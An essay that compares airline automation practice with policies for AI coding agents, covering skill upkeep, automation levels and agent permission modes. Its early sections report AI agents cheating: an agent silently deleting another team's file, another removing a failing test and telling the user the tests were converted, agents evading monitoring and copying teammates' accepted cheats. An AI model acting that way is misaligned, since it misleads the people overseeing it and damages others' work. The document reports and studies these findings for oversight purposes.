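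Models vary a great deal in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward hacking test of 20 models. The test measures the share of runs in which each model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

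The rate can also differ sharply between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Small differences don't mean much, because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. None of this could plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, so an employer's choice of model may matter more than anything in its rules.

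Agents cheat in real work as well, though serious cases are fairly rare. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of them, and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. One agent that had to update a set of tests removed one it couldn't get to work, then told the user it had converted the tests. If each change took one session and the 2% rate carried over, a payments team approving six changes per engineer per day would see a severe case roughly once a day.

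Pilots get a cockpit warning when the autopilot disconnects, but asking an AI agent afterwards about what it did isn't a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the institute treats its rates as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and when asked about it they called it wrong less than half the time.

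Cheating can also spread from one AI agent to another, which makes agents even less like autopilots. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat on a new task with nothing in the shared record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An airline can repair a faulty autopilot without worrying that the rest of the fleet has copied the fault, but an employer that catches a cheating agent may also need to clear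 the cheat from any record that other agents can read.

One airline habit does help here. The pilot monitoring watches the aircraft's actual speed and height as well as the autopilot's mode. Staff can likewise judge an agent by results it can't alter, such as tests it hasn't seen, instead of by its own report. In Zhang's example, counting the tests before and after would have caught the problem. People and AI reviewers can both be unreliable at spotting cheats, so Efroni plants known loopholes in tasks where an automatic check can detect whether an agent uses them. An employer could try this on a new model before trusting it with live work.

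Still, the skeptics are largely right about cheating. Airline rules are designed for machines that can fail but don't evade the people checking them. Banks have long guarded against staff who might falsify records, for example by not letting the person who makes a payment also approve it. Their controls are probably a better template for this part of an AI policy.

### Jobs that do resemble flying

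Some jobs, however, are very close to flying. Lazarus writes that nothing in medicine corresponds to near-zero visibility at an airfield, but anesthesia has closed-loop systems that resemble an autopilot. They measure the patient's condition and adjust the drugs to keep it near a target. Ong and colleagues point out that clinicians using these systems must understand the operating limits and know when to override the machine or switch to manual control, such as when the patient's readings drift outside the expected range. As in flying, the goal is measurable, the readings update continuously, and a few minutes' delay can do permanent harm.

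The safe range may differ from one patient to the next. A closed-loop system also differs in kind from a language model, which is partly why it resembles an autopilot. But the clinician's position is what matters for the rules. The clinician has to watch a process that usually runs well, recognize when it doesn't, and take over in time.

On-call engineers are in a similar position even though their AI agent is a language model. The payments team has a clear goal, which is for each customer to pay once. A graph of duplicate payments would show a fault within minutes, and the team can return to an older version of the code. The engineer on call therefore has the warning sign, the time to act and the simpler way of working that a step-down rule needs. Operators of power grids and chemical plants have much the same, which is unsurprising because research on automation in plants and cockpits developed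 together.

These jobs are a minority of all work, so the skeptics may be right about most jobs but wrong about many of the dangerous ones. Most people also do several kinds of task. An anesthetist who supervises a closed-loop system in the morning might use an AI assistant in the afternoon to help advise a frail patient on whether to have surgery. Airline rules fit the first task well and the second badly. Employers should therefore judge whether the rules fit by looking at tasks, and often at individual mistakes, rather than at job titles.

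### A test for placing a job

To place a job, take one of its common tasks and a serious mistake that AI could plausibly make in it. Then work through these questions:

1. Would two competent people agree that it was a mistake?
2. If nobody went looking for it, how long would it take to show?
3. How long would it take before undoing it became very expensive or impossible?
4. Would the sign of trouble come from something the AI can't alter?

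If competent people wouldn't agree, the task belongs in the third row of the table below. Otherwise, comparing the answers to the second and third questions shows whether a mistake would be noticed in time for someone to act. An hour may be soon enough for a payments team but far too late for an anesthetist.

| What happens to the mistake | Examples | What to borrow from airlines |
|---|---|---|
| It shows while someone can still undo it | Double charging, a patient's readings drifting under anesthesia | Live monitoring, step-down rules and practice in taking over |
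| It shows only when it is too late | A missed notice clause | A second person's confirmation before the work goes out |
| It may never show, or people can't agree that it is one | Advice on whether to have surgery | Little beyond making a named person responsible |
| It is cheap to fix whenever it shows | A typing error in meeting notes | Probably nothing |

Live monitoring is of little use if the AI could alter the signs of trouble, so an independent check has to come first. Many tasks will fit more than one row. The payments change could double-charge customers within the hour and also leave a security hole that nobody notices until a thief exploits it. The team therefore needs both someone watching the graph on Friday evening and a careful review before the agent deploys anything.

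## The case for keeping only skills that repay their cost

Engineers must still understand the payments code to watch the graph on Friday evening and review changes carefully, and keeping up that understanding takes time. If each of the eight engineers worked without the agent for half a day a week, the team would spend a tenth of its hours on work the agent could do faster.

People who take the economic view agree that some of this practice is worthwhile, but they want to weigh its costs against its benefits. They treat human skill as a reserve, like a backup generator. A hospital buys a generator because a power cut could kill patients, while a small shop may just close until the power returns. An employer can similarly ask how likely anyone is to need a skill, how much harm its absence would do, and whether something cheaper would work.

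### How a better checker makes skill less valuable

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) turns this view into a mathematical model. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their main example is similar to that of the payments team. Staff review changes to an important software service, and an automated checker does much of the detailed work. When the checker goes down, or the software changes in a way it can't handle, the staff have to find the errors themselves.

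In the model, evidence that a change contains an error comes from basic signs anyone could see, the checker, and the reviewers' skill. These add up to E, and reviewers catch the error with probability Φ(√E − 1.645), where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal bell curve. The 1.645 comes from a rule that reviewers may wrongly reject only 5% of sound changes. Without such a limit, they could catch every error by rejecting everything.

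Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. In the paper's main illustration, the basic signs are worth 0.25, and a moderately skilled staff adds 2.46. Putting these values into the formula shows how much that skill is worth with different checkers:

| Checker | Errors caught without skilled staff | Errors caught with skilled staff | Gain from skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (it has failed) | 13% | 50% | 37 points |
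| Weak (adds 2.25) | 47% | 72% | 25 points |
| Strong (adds 16) | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.5 points |

An organization that pays for skill only while it is worth the money will therefore pay for less of it when the checker improves. The managers in the model cut back even though they foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every error, so complacency doesn't explain their choice.

Some tools are exceptions because they make an expert more valuable, for example by producing output that only an expert can interpret. Improving a weak checker can also raise the return on skill if the limit on false alarms is below about 2.3%. But if the checker can already catch at least half of the errors without skilled staff, improving it lowers the return on skill whatever the limit.

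### The first day without the checker

Gan and Gan then simulate three organizations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each has gone a long time without an interruption and has settled on the amount of practice that suits it.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
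| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These numbers come from a model with made-up settings, not from data on real organizations. The model assumes the checker is down 20% of the time, which few employers would tolerate. A checker that failed less often would probably leave even less reason to practice. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. It fits studies in which doctors and pilots performed worse without automation after using it routinely, though those studies don't show that this mechanism was the cause.

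The organization with the best checker still does better overall, missing 8.8% of errors over a long simulated history, against 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But its misses are concentrated in interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors, against 23.0%. A company that can refund its customers might reasonably accept that, but a power grid operator might not. Anyone who wanted to slip in a harmful change would also do it during an interruption.

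### Training that arrives too late

An employer could let skills fade and plan to retrain people if the checker fails. Gan and Gan illustrate the problem with an organization that needs a skill level of 1 and loses 10% of its remaining skill each period. If training starts when the checker fails, it doesn't help until four periods later.

| Periods since the failure | Skill, starting from 1 | Skill, starting from 1.372 |
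|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |
| 4 | New training starts to help | New training starts to help |

The starting level of 1.372 is 1 divided by 0.9 cubed. New training takes four periods to count, so the organization must make four decisions without it. It makes the first at the moment of failure, before it has lost any skill, so it has had only three losses by the fourth decision. Dividing by 0.9 four times, which gives 1.524, would include a loss that comes after the fourth decision.

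A longer delay makes the buffer much bigger. If training took twelve periods to help, the organization would need to start with about 3.2 times the required skill. It would need less if some trainees were already partway through, if coping with the failure also gave people useful practice, or if the checker came back sooner.

For the payments team, most interruptions will last hours. People forget little in that time, so the team hardly needs a buffer, but that is also too short a time to retrain. The team will have to rely on what the on-call engineer can already do. The buffer matters more for a long loss, such as when a supplier withdraws a model that the company has built its work around.

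### What a minimum would cost

So far the organization has minimized the average combined cost of errors and skill upkeep. It could instead promise to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In Gan and Gan's illustration, this promise doesn't raise the combined cost with the two weaker checkers, because organizations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises that cost by about 15%.

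Even then, if both start with the same skill, the organization with the best checker pays less than half as much as the one with the weakest. An employer can therefore have a very good checker and keep a decent reserve, at the expense of only a small part of what the checker saves. A minimum also means employers don't have to estimate how often rare failures happen, which most could only guess. The law already sets minimums for recent practice in nuclear plants and airlines.

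To meet a stricter promise of catching 90% of errors without the checker, the middle organization would need about 3.4 times its current skill. It might do better to keep a second checker, delay its decisions or suspend the service. It could also accept more false alarms. If the organization with the best checker let its reviewers hold back 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, it would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%, with no extra training.

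How much skill an employer keeps also depends heavily on how much of the harm from errors it bears. When the middle organization bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps less than a quarter as much skill and catches 23% of errors at the start of a failure, down from 50%. If shops and their customers bear most of the cost of a double charge, the payments company will probably keep less skill than they would want, because a skill that doesn't repay its cost to the employer can still be well worth keeping for everyone else.

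### Which workers to keep in practice

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines which workers' skills a firm should maintain through practice. In its two-period model, an AI does a task better than the worker but sometimes fails, and the worker then has to do it alone. The firm decides how much of the work to route through the worker. Routing more work through the worker lowers output in the first period but leaves the worker more skilled in the second.

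One model separates how good the AI's work is from how often the AI works at all. If workers can't change employers, a future AI that fails less often reduces the skill the firm wants to keep, but one that does better work makes no difference. This seems to contradict Gan and Gan's model, where a better checker does reduce that skill. The difference is in when skill is useful. Gan and Gan's reviewers add something while the checker is working, so a better checker makes them less useful day to day. In the other model, workers' skill is useful only when the AI fails. Code review is more like Gan and Gan's model, and a remote specialist who helps a stuck driverless car is more like the other.

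Skills also take more effort to keep when the AI is more reliable. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn partly by handling failures, so they learn less when failures are rare. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of the paper's examples, a worker needs to stay involved in 57% of the work to hold a skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The firm would therefore put more effort into keeping a skill it needs less often, which is a fairly good argument for giving it up.

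A firm that wants only a fallback should give the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they cost the least to train to a useful level. On the payments team, those are the two newer engineers. But the pattern can reverse when workers can easily change jobs. In the model, firms pay standard wages, so they compete by offering work that builds skill, which appeals most to workers who are already skilled. The payments company might then give the interesting manual repairs to its senior engineers and leave the newer ones to work with the agent, even though everyone takes a turn on call.

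The model also assumes that workers at least as good as the AI never lose skill, which is doubtful because experienced people also lose skills they don't practice. As a theory, it is more useful for showing the direction of the incentives than for deciding how many hours anyone should practice.

### Which jobs to keep

A bank's research lab has proposed a way to decide about whole jobs before automating them. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, work at Santander AI Lab, though their protocol isn't official Santander policy. It puts each role through five tests, which they call gates:

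1. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15%, or the person keeps the job.
2. If the role depends too much on know-how that is hard to write down, the person keeps it.
3. If removing the person would leave the organization too fragile, the person keeps it.
4. If regulators are likely to require human oversight, the AI does the work and a person supervises.
5. If customers or staff would lose too much trust, the AI assists and a person decides.

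A role gets a risk score from 0 to 1 at each of the last four gates, and it fails a gate if it scores 0.70 or more. A role that passes all four still gets a human supervisor if the weighted average of its scores is 0.60 or more, because several moderate risks can add up to a serious one.

The lab tried this on four hypothetical roles, each with a 50% net benefit if automated. Invoice entry passed every test, so the AI took it over. Coaching managers failed on trust, with a score of 0.83, so a person kept the decisions. Senior architecture review (judging the design of large systems) scored 0.80 on know-how and stayed with people.

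The role closest to the payments team's on-call work is incident triage, which means deciding which faults need attention first. It scored only 0.08 on know-how but 0.82 on fragility, so it also stayed with people. A skill that is easy to write down can still be worth keeping, because the organization would be in trouble if nobody could use it at short notice.

The protocol also covers a problem that role-by-role decisions can miss. A company might automate one step after another, each for a good reason, until nobody can run the whole process. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues would issue a warning when AI does at least 80% of a process, measured by working time. Oddly, a single human step required by regulators cancels the warning, even though a legally required signature doesn't show that the signer could do the work.

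The scores call for caution because the lab's own experts chose the weights and limits, two analysts could score the same role differently, and a study comparing the protocol with real outcomes has no results yet. The protocol also preserves jobs, while the economic argument is about skills. Someone can keep a job and get worse at it, and Gan and Gan point out that simulations or exercises might maintain a skill after the job is gone. An employer could still use the five questions without relying on the numerical scores.

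### The argument for letting skills lapse

None of this means an employer should keep every skill, and the case for letting some go gets stronger as AI outperforms people by a wider margin. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports one of the widest measured gaps, in medicine. It announces a study in the journal *Science* that tests a later version of the diagnostic system Margondai and colleagues cite.

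The test uses the same 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how Microsoft's researchers turned them into simulations. The doctor or AI starts with very little information, then chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to give a diagnosis. Each question or test has a realistic cost. One program supplies the answers and generates plausible results for tests that the original patient never had. Another judges whether the final diagnosis is right.

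Microsoft's diagnostic AI was right in 83% of complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 cases like the hard ones, and the AI is unavailable for ten of them. Physicians who had kept up their skills would get three or four of those ten right. But if they kept up their skills by handling another ten cases without AI, they would get about five fewer of those right than the AI would have. The practice would therefore lose more correct diagnoses than the three or four, at most, that it saved during the outage. A second AI system as good as the first would get about eight of the ten outage cases right, and physicians wouldn't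 need to practice.

People may not add much by checking the AI's work either. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, commenting on another study for the Science Media Centre, cites an experiment on patient-care decisions. Physicians using OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and physicians without AI scored 34%. If the combination is no better than the AI alone, the hospital is paying for a reviewer who doesn't improve the result.

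Most people have already given up many skills without regret. Few accountants still add up long columns by hand, and their clients' books are no worse for it. The blog post *Coding Without AI Will Become a Hobby* (2026) predicts that programming by hand will become something people do for enjoyment, like grinding their own coffee beans. On this view, an employer that insists on manual practice is paying to preserve a skill out of nostalgia.

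### What people are still needed for

When the AI is working on the kind of case it handles well, going back to an unaided generalist gains nothing. On the Microsoft figures, abolishing a rule that required this would more than double the share of patients who get a correct diagnosis. People who want to borrow airline rules should accept this. Reducing automation makes sense for pilots because a competent pilot can fly the aircraft safely by hand, but the generalists in this test were wrong about most of the hard cases.

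The gap in real hospitals is probably smaller. According to EconoTimes, the study used simulated cases and compared the AI with individual physicians, not with teams of specialists. The study also didn't measure whether patients got better, and Microsoft is planning a hospital study. In another test, an OpenAI model and physicians diagnosed emergency patients from their records. The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Keeping physicians as a fallback is much easier to justify if they score 12 points below the AI rather than 47.

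In an outage, though, the size of the gap hardly matters, because the alternative may be no diagnosis at all. A second AI is a good backup only if it doesn't fail along with the first. Two systems may run in the same data center, depend on the same supplier or, as Gan and Gan warn, rely on the same incorrect reference material. An outage at a cloud provider could take down the payments service, the agent and the backup agent together. Physicians can also practice without putting patients at risk, either by working through old cases or by committing to a diagnosis before they see the AI's and then using both. That removes most of the harm in the 1,000-case example, though it still takes time.

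Errors outside the AI's range are a different problem because people get no warning of them. The AI got 17% of the hard cases wrong. If physicians did as well on those as on the rest, and someone knew which ones to give them, total accuracy would rise from 83% to about 89%. That estimate is generous, since the cases the AI gets wrong are probably hard for people too. The benefit may be larger when the work changes, for instance when a new disease appears or the payments company enters a country with unfamiliar banking rules. But the work would then be new to people too, so testing their unaided skill on last year's routine cases could overstate how useful that skill would be.

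A hospital that wanted to check a new version of the AI on its own patients would also need people who could diagnose those patients correctly without it. A small group of experts could do this by checking samples of the AI's work, so not every physician would have to keep the skill, just as a company employs auditors instead of teaching accounting to all its staff. The experiment with GPT-4 suggests that hospitals shouldn't put a reviewer on every case without checking that the reviewer helps, but it is one experiment with an old model.

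However, someone has to train that small group. Each employer can sensibly plan to hire experts instead of training them, but if they all do so, there will soon be nobody to hire. Singh and colleagues find a related problem in their model. When skills are portable and workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms train less than they would if their staff couldn't leave. A lapsed skill is easy to recover while plenty of people elsewhere still have it, but much harder once the last people who could teach it have retired.

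### What the payments team might keep

The economic view works best on particular skills, because most jobs contain some that are worth keeping and some that aren't. The payments team could sort its own like this:

| Skill | When the team would need it | What else might do | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting double charges and restoring the old code | Within the hour, perhaps with the agent down | Automatic restoration, if it works | Everyone on call keeps it |
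| Judging whether the agent's changes are safe | Every day | Automatic tests, for some errors | All reviewers keep it, and the team tests them with planted errors |
| Tracing a fault that restoring the old code doesn't fix | A few times a year | A colleague who can be reached quickly | Three or four engineers keep it |
| Writing routine code by hand | Rarely, and it can usually wait | Another AI, or a delay | Let it lapse |

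An engineer can rehearse the first skill in just an hour on a copy of the service, and it would have ended the Friday incident. The last decision is the riskiest because engineers learned to judge and trace code largely by writing it. If they stop writing it, they may also lose those skills, which the team meant to keep.

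## Can AI use be divided into fixed levels?

The payments team has sorted its skills and knows what to practice, but it still has no rule on how much its agent may do. It could adopt fixed automation levels, though airlines have tried these in daily use and the FAA now advises against all but the lowest and highest. The team would pick a number, perhaps 3 out of 5, and everyone would know what the agent could do alone. GitLab and the US Defense Department already number their levels for AI, much as American Airlines did for autoflight systems in the 1990s.

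### Ten steps and four functions

The best-known scale of automation has ten steps. Sheridan and Verplank devised the original for undersea teleoperation, in which people control underwater machines from a distance, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of companies' own AI agents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a refined version in 2000, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces. In slightly simpler words, it runs like this:

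| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
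| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

An AI assistant goes no further than step 4. An agent that needs approval for each action is at step 5, and one that deploys its own changes and reports afterwards is at step 7.

The steps don't all measure the same thing. Steps 2 to 4 are about how many options the computer offers, and steps 5 and 6 are about whether the person can say no. From step 7 upwards, the main difference is how much the person hears about what the computer has done. An agent at step 7 could double-charge just as many customers as one at step 10, though the team would probably find out sooner at step 7.

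Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The ten steps describe only the deciding, and a machine can automate each function to a different degree. The payments agent might collect error logs by itself, suggest a likely cause, wait for an engineer to choose a fix, and then deploy that fix by itself. A single number for the whole job would not show these differences.

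Airlines needed something pilots could remember, so their schemes were much shorter. Gawron mentions operators that recognize only three levels, the same three that Vanderburgh taught. Written policies could be vaguer. *Automation Philosophy*, an airline's policy posted on a pilots' forum, requires crews to use automation "at the level most appropriate" to safety, passenger comfort, public relations, schedule and economy. Those aims can easily conflict. The policy doesn't list the levels, though it warns crews to be ready for a more basic mode when they are busy.

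This vagueness was normal. CAAS, Singapore's aviation regulator, describes a US safety group's review of 16 airline automation policies. The most common rule was to use whichever level of automation best supported the operation of the aircraft. CAAS considers this workable if the crew understands what the automation does, but a crew with that understanding has little need for the rule.

### Why airlines gave up rigid levels

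The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) describes several airlines that instead defined their automation levels as a rigid hierarchy. After using it in training and on ordinary flights, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots switch the systems on and off separately and in many combinations. The airlines then rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination.

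The working group also found that some airlines required the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances. This is a precedent for employers who tell staff that using AI is no longer optional, but the FAA did not later recommend that airline policy.

The evidence against levels is weaker than the FAA's firm advice might suggest. It comes from interviews and other documents, and the group doesn't say how many "several" is or compare the safety records of airlines with and without levels. But these airlines had chosen levels themselves and had no obvious reason to abandon them if they worked.

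An FAA committee wanted flightpath policies to replace automation policies. In Recommendation 16-10, it noted that some airlines gave detailed guidance on which systems to use in which conditions, while others just listed the levels of automation and let crews decide which to use and when.

The FAA drew on this experience in paragraph 4.2.2 of its 2022 circular. It accepts that levels can be useful for communication, but finds a single scale of levels hard to apply in flight. The exceptions are the highest and lowest levels, everything on and everything off, because each describes exactly one state. The FAA advises airlines to give pilots strategies for combining the systems in particular situations, with enough flexibility for unusual ones.

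Dropping the levels doesn't remove the need for guidance. *Smoothing Automation's Path* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that Michel Masson, an official at the European aviation safety agency, argued that crews needed more help deciding exactly how much automation to use for each task. ICAO (2022), the United Nations aviation agency, notes that some airlines have defined levels to guide pilots' choices, but that defining them isn't enough by itself.

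### Three systems, eight combinations

The middle levels of a fixed scale can group together different combinations of automation. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022) groups an airliner's automation into three systems: the autopilot with its flight director, the autothrottle, and the flight management system. If each is either on or off, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A scale that counts how many systems are on has only four levels, and each of the two middle levels covers three combinations.

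| Systems on | Combinations at this step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything off |
| 1 | Autopilot only, autothrottle only, or flight management system only |
| 2 | Autopilot and autothrottle, autopilot and flight management system, or autothrottle and flight management system |
| 3 | Everything on |

Six of the eight combinations fall into the two middle steps, three in each. The three at step 1 leave the pilot with different jobs. With only the autopilot on, the pilot manages thrust and monitors speed. With only the autothrottle on, the pilot steers by hand. With only the flight management system on, the pilot steers and manages thrust, following a route the computer has calculated. A monitoring pilot who heard "level 1" wouldn't know which of these jobs to watch for.

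Confusion about which combination of systems is on can be dangerous. CAAS describes crews making control inputs that would have been right with the autopilot off. If the autothrottle was still on in a mode that didn't suit those inputs, the aircraft often ended up with the wrong path or energy. Knowing only how many systems were on wouldn't have helped the crew, because they needed to know which one was on.

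An airline could give every combination of systems its own number, but then it would have to rank them. The University of Dubuque's *Automation Management* (2015), a procedure for student pilots, has four levels based on two systems. Level 2 is the autopilot without a computed flight plan, and level 3 is the flight plan without the autopilot, but the school could just as well have swapped them. Three systems allow 48 rankings, even if switching a system on must never lower the level.

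Real aircraft have more combinations. If the flight director counts separately, as it did earlier, there are 16, and six of them share the middle step. The autopilot also has several modes, which multiply the number again. Crews wouldn't use every combination, but they use enough to make a short ladder misleading.

Abbott, an FAA specialist who co-chaired the 2013 working group, draws much the same lesson in *Some Lessons Learned About Flight Deck Automated Systems* (2015). Abbott prefers the term "automated systems" to "automation" because an aircraft has many systems of different kinds.

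### Following the rule and missing the target

The FAA's worry that automation policies shift responsibility onto the machine would hold even if automation could be divided into perfectly ordered levels. Suppose an airline required crews to use the flight management system for every descent. A crew could follow that rule and still arrive near the runway too high and too fast. Under the usual 1,000-foot rule for a stable approach, by contrast, the crew must choose how to achieve the right path and speed, and is responsible for the result.

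A policy about levels of automation also leaves out some important decisions, such as whether to refuse an instruction rather than choose a level of automation for carrying it out. The FAA committee gave the example of a complicated instruction from air traffic control. Pilots naturally tend to comply, even when complying would make the flightpath harder to manage, so the committee wanted policies to stress that they should refuse such an instruction.

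For the payments team, the equivalent of the flightpath is that each customer pays once. If the team's only rule had been "level 3 for payments code", the engineer who approved Friday's change could have followed it, and some customers would still have paid twice. The engineer could also have left the change until Monday, an option that no level describes.

### Levels for AI agents

Designers of AI scales have mostly tried to rank the whole relationship between a person and an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs the work while the agent helps on request. A level 2 user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over the agent's part at any time. A level 3 user is a consultant who gives feedback while the agent leads. A level 4 user is an approver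 who signs off on important actions or helps when the agent gets stuck. A level 5 user is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise affect the work.

This scheme's main strength is that it separates autonomy from ability. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 if its designers make it wait for instructions, and a weak one can operate at level 5 on a simple task. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency, because its only tool is a calculator.

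Even so, the levels bundle together choices that designers could make separately. When a system moves from level 2 to level 3, the agent takes the lead in planning, and the user may also lose the ability to take over directly. A designer could easily let the agent plan and still let the user step in. Some boundaries also matter less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that earns money by itself may be only slightly more dangerous than one that first needs a single easy approval, though they are at different levels.

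One proposal is that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and working environment, so giving the agent access to a new database could invalidate it. Such a certificate is much more informative than a level number alone, because an employer that merely permits "level 4 agents" hasn't decided whether they can read test data or deploy code to every customer.

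Their suggested test is less convincing. It first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until the agent succeeds often enough, and assigns a level based on how much help it needed. This partly measures ability, which they wanted to keep separate from the level. An agent that could do the whole job alone might get a high level even if its designers meant it to consult people throughout.

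The names are confusing too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, compares this scale with a 2023 one by Morris and colleagues. The AI is the consultant at level 2 of the older scale, but the user is the consultant at level 3 of the newer one. Two departments could both approve "consultant" agents and mean nearly opposite things. The 2013 working group found a similar lack of common terms among airlines, where even "automation" had different meanings within one company.

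Other designers identify several dimensions and then merge them into one set of levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts with four dimensions of authority and ends with five levels. Even if each dimension had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations, so five levels must combine some or leave some out.

AI levels can still be useful. The TrustX framework adopts the scale by Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. A company with hundreds of agents could reasonably use such a scale to decide which to examine first. The framework also cites the standard levels of driving automation, which have helped to anchor regulation. The FAA accepts these uses of levels for communication. Levels work less well when an engineer has to work out from the number how to handle a particular change. A single number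 for the whole job is also a poor description of agents that are reliable at one task and poor at the next.

### Modes that the software enforces

A pilot can ignore an airline's definition of level 2, but a coding agent can refuse to act outside its permitted mode. This might rescue levels for AI, because the software would apply them whether or not anyone remembered the policy. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has six such modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes what the agent can do in each without asking a person:

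| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands such as copying |
| Plan | Reading files, plus some commands that a second AI model approves |
| Auto | Everything, with background safety checks by the second model |
| Don't ask | Only actions that someone has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

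The modes are precisely defined, but they can't be ranked from least to most autonomous. "Accept edits" lets the agent change files, which "plan" normally blocks until a person approves the plan. But "plan" can allow commands that would need approval under "accept edits". "Don't ask" is even harder to rank. It looks like one of the most autonomous modes because it never interrupts anyone, but it blocks everything that isn't on the list. With a short list, it might be the most restrictive mode in practice.

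OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls on its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. In one setup, the agent can only read files and never asks for approval. In another, it has no sandbox and also never asks. A scale based on how often the agent asks would put both setups at the same level, even though the agent can delete the user's files in the second.

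OpenAI's *Auto-review* leaves the sandbox and the approval policy unchanged, but a second AI agent reviews eligible requests instead of the user. An employer that requires "approval before network access" therefore needs to specify whether a person must approve.

Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, seems to have repeated part of the airlines' experience within a year. In April, GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, announced three permission levels: default, bypass approvals, and Autopilot. The top two both let the agent act without permission, but Autopilot also kept going when a decision was needed, whereas an agent on the middle level stopped, as Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* explains. The single scale therefore combined whether the agent needed permission with who made the judgment calls.

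Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* now states that "Autopilot is an agent mode, not a permission level", except in an older version of the system that the company is retiring. The new permission levels are manual, assisted (an AI judge assesses each action) and allow all. They form a more sensible scale because they differ only in how actions get approved, and sandboxing is a separate setting. However, Autopilot still approves every action automatically, so agent modes and permission levels aren't completely separate.

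### What enforcement can't fix

Enforcement does solve one problem that airlines had. The software defines each mode by what it permits, so engineers can quickly settle a disagreement about what "manual" means. Employers can also rule out modes more easily than an airline can remove a combination from the cockpit. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators stop the agent from skipping permission prompts. OpenAI requires Codex to stay inside a sandbox when used internally.

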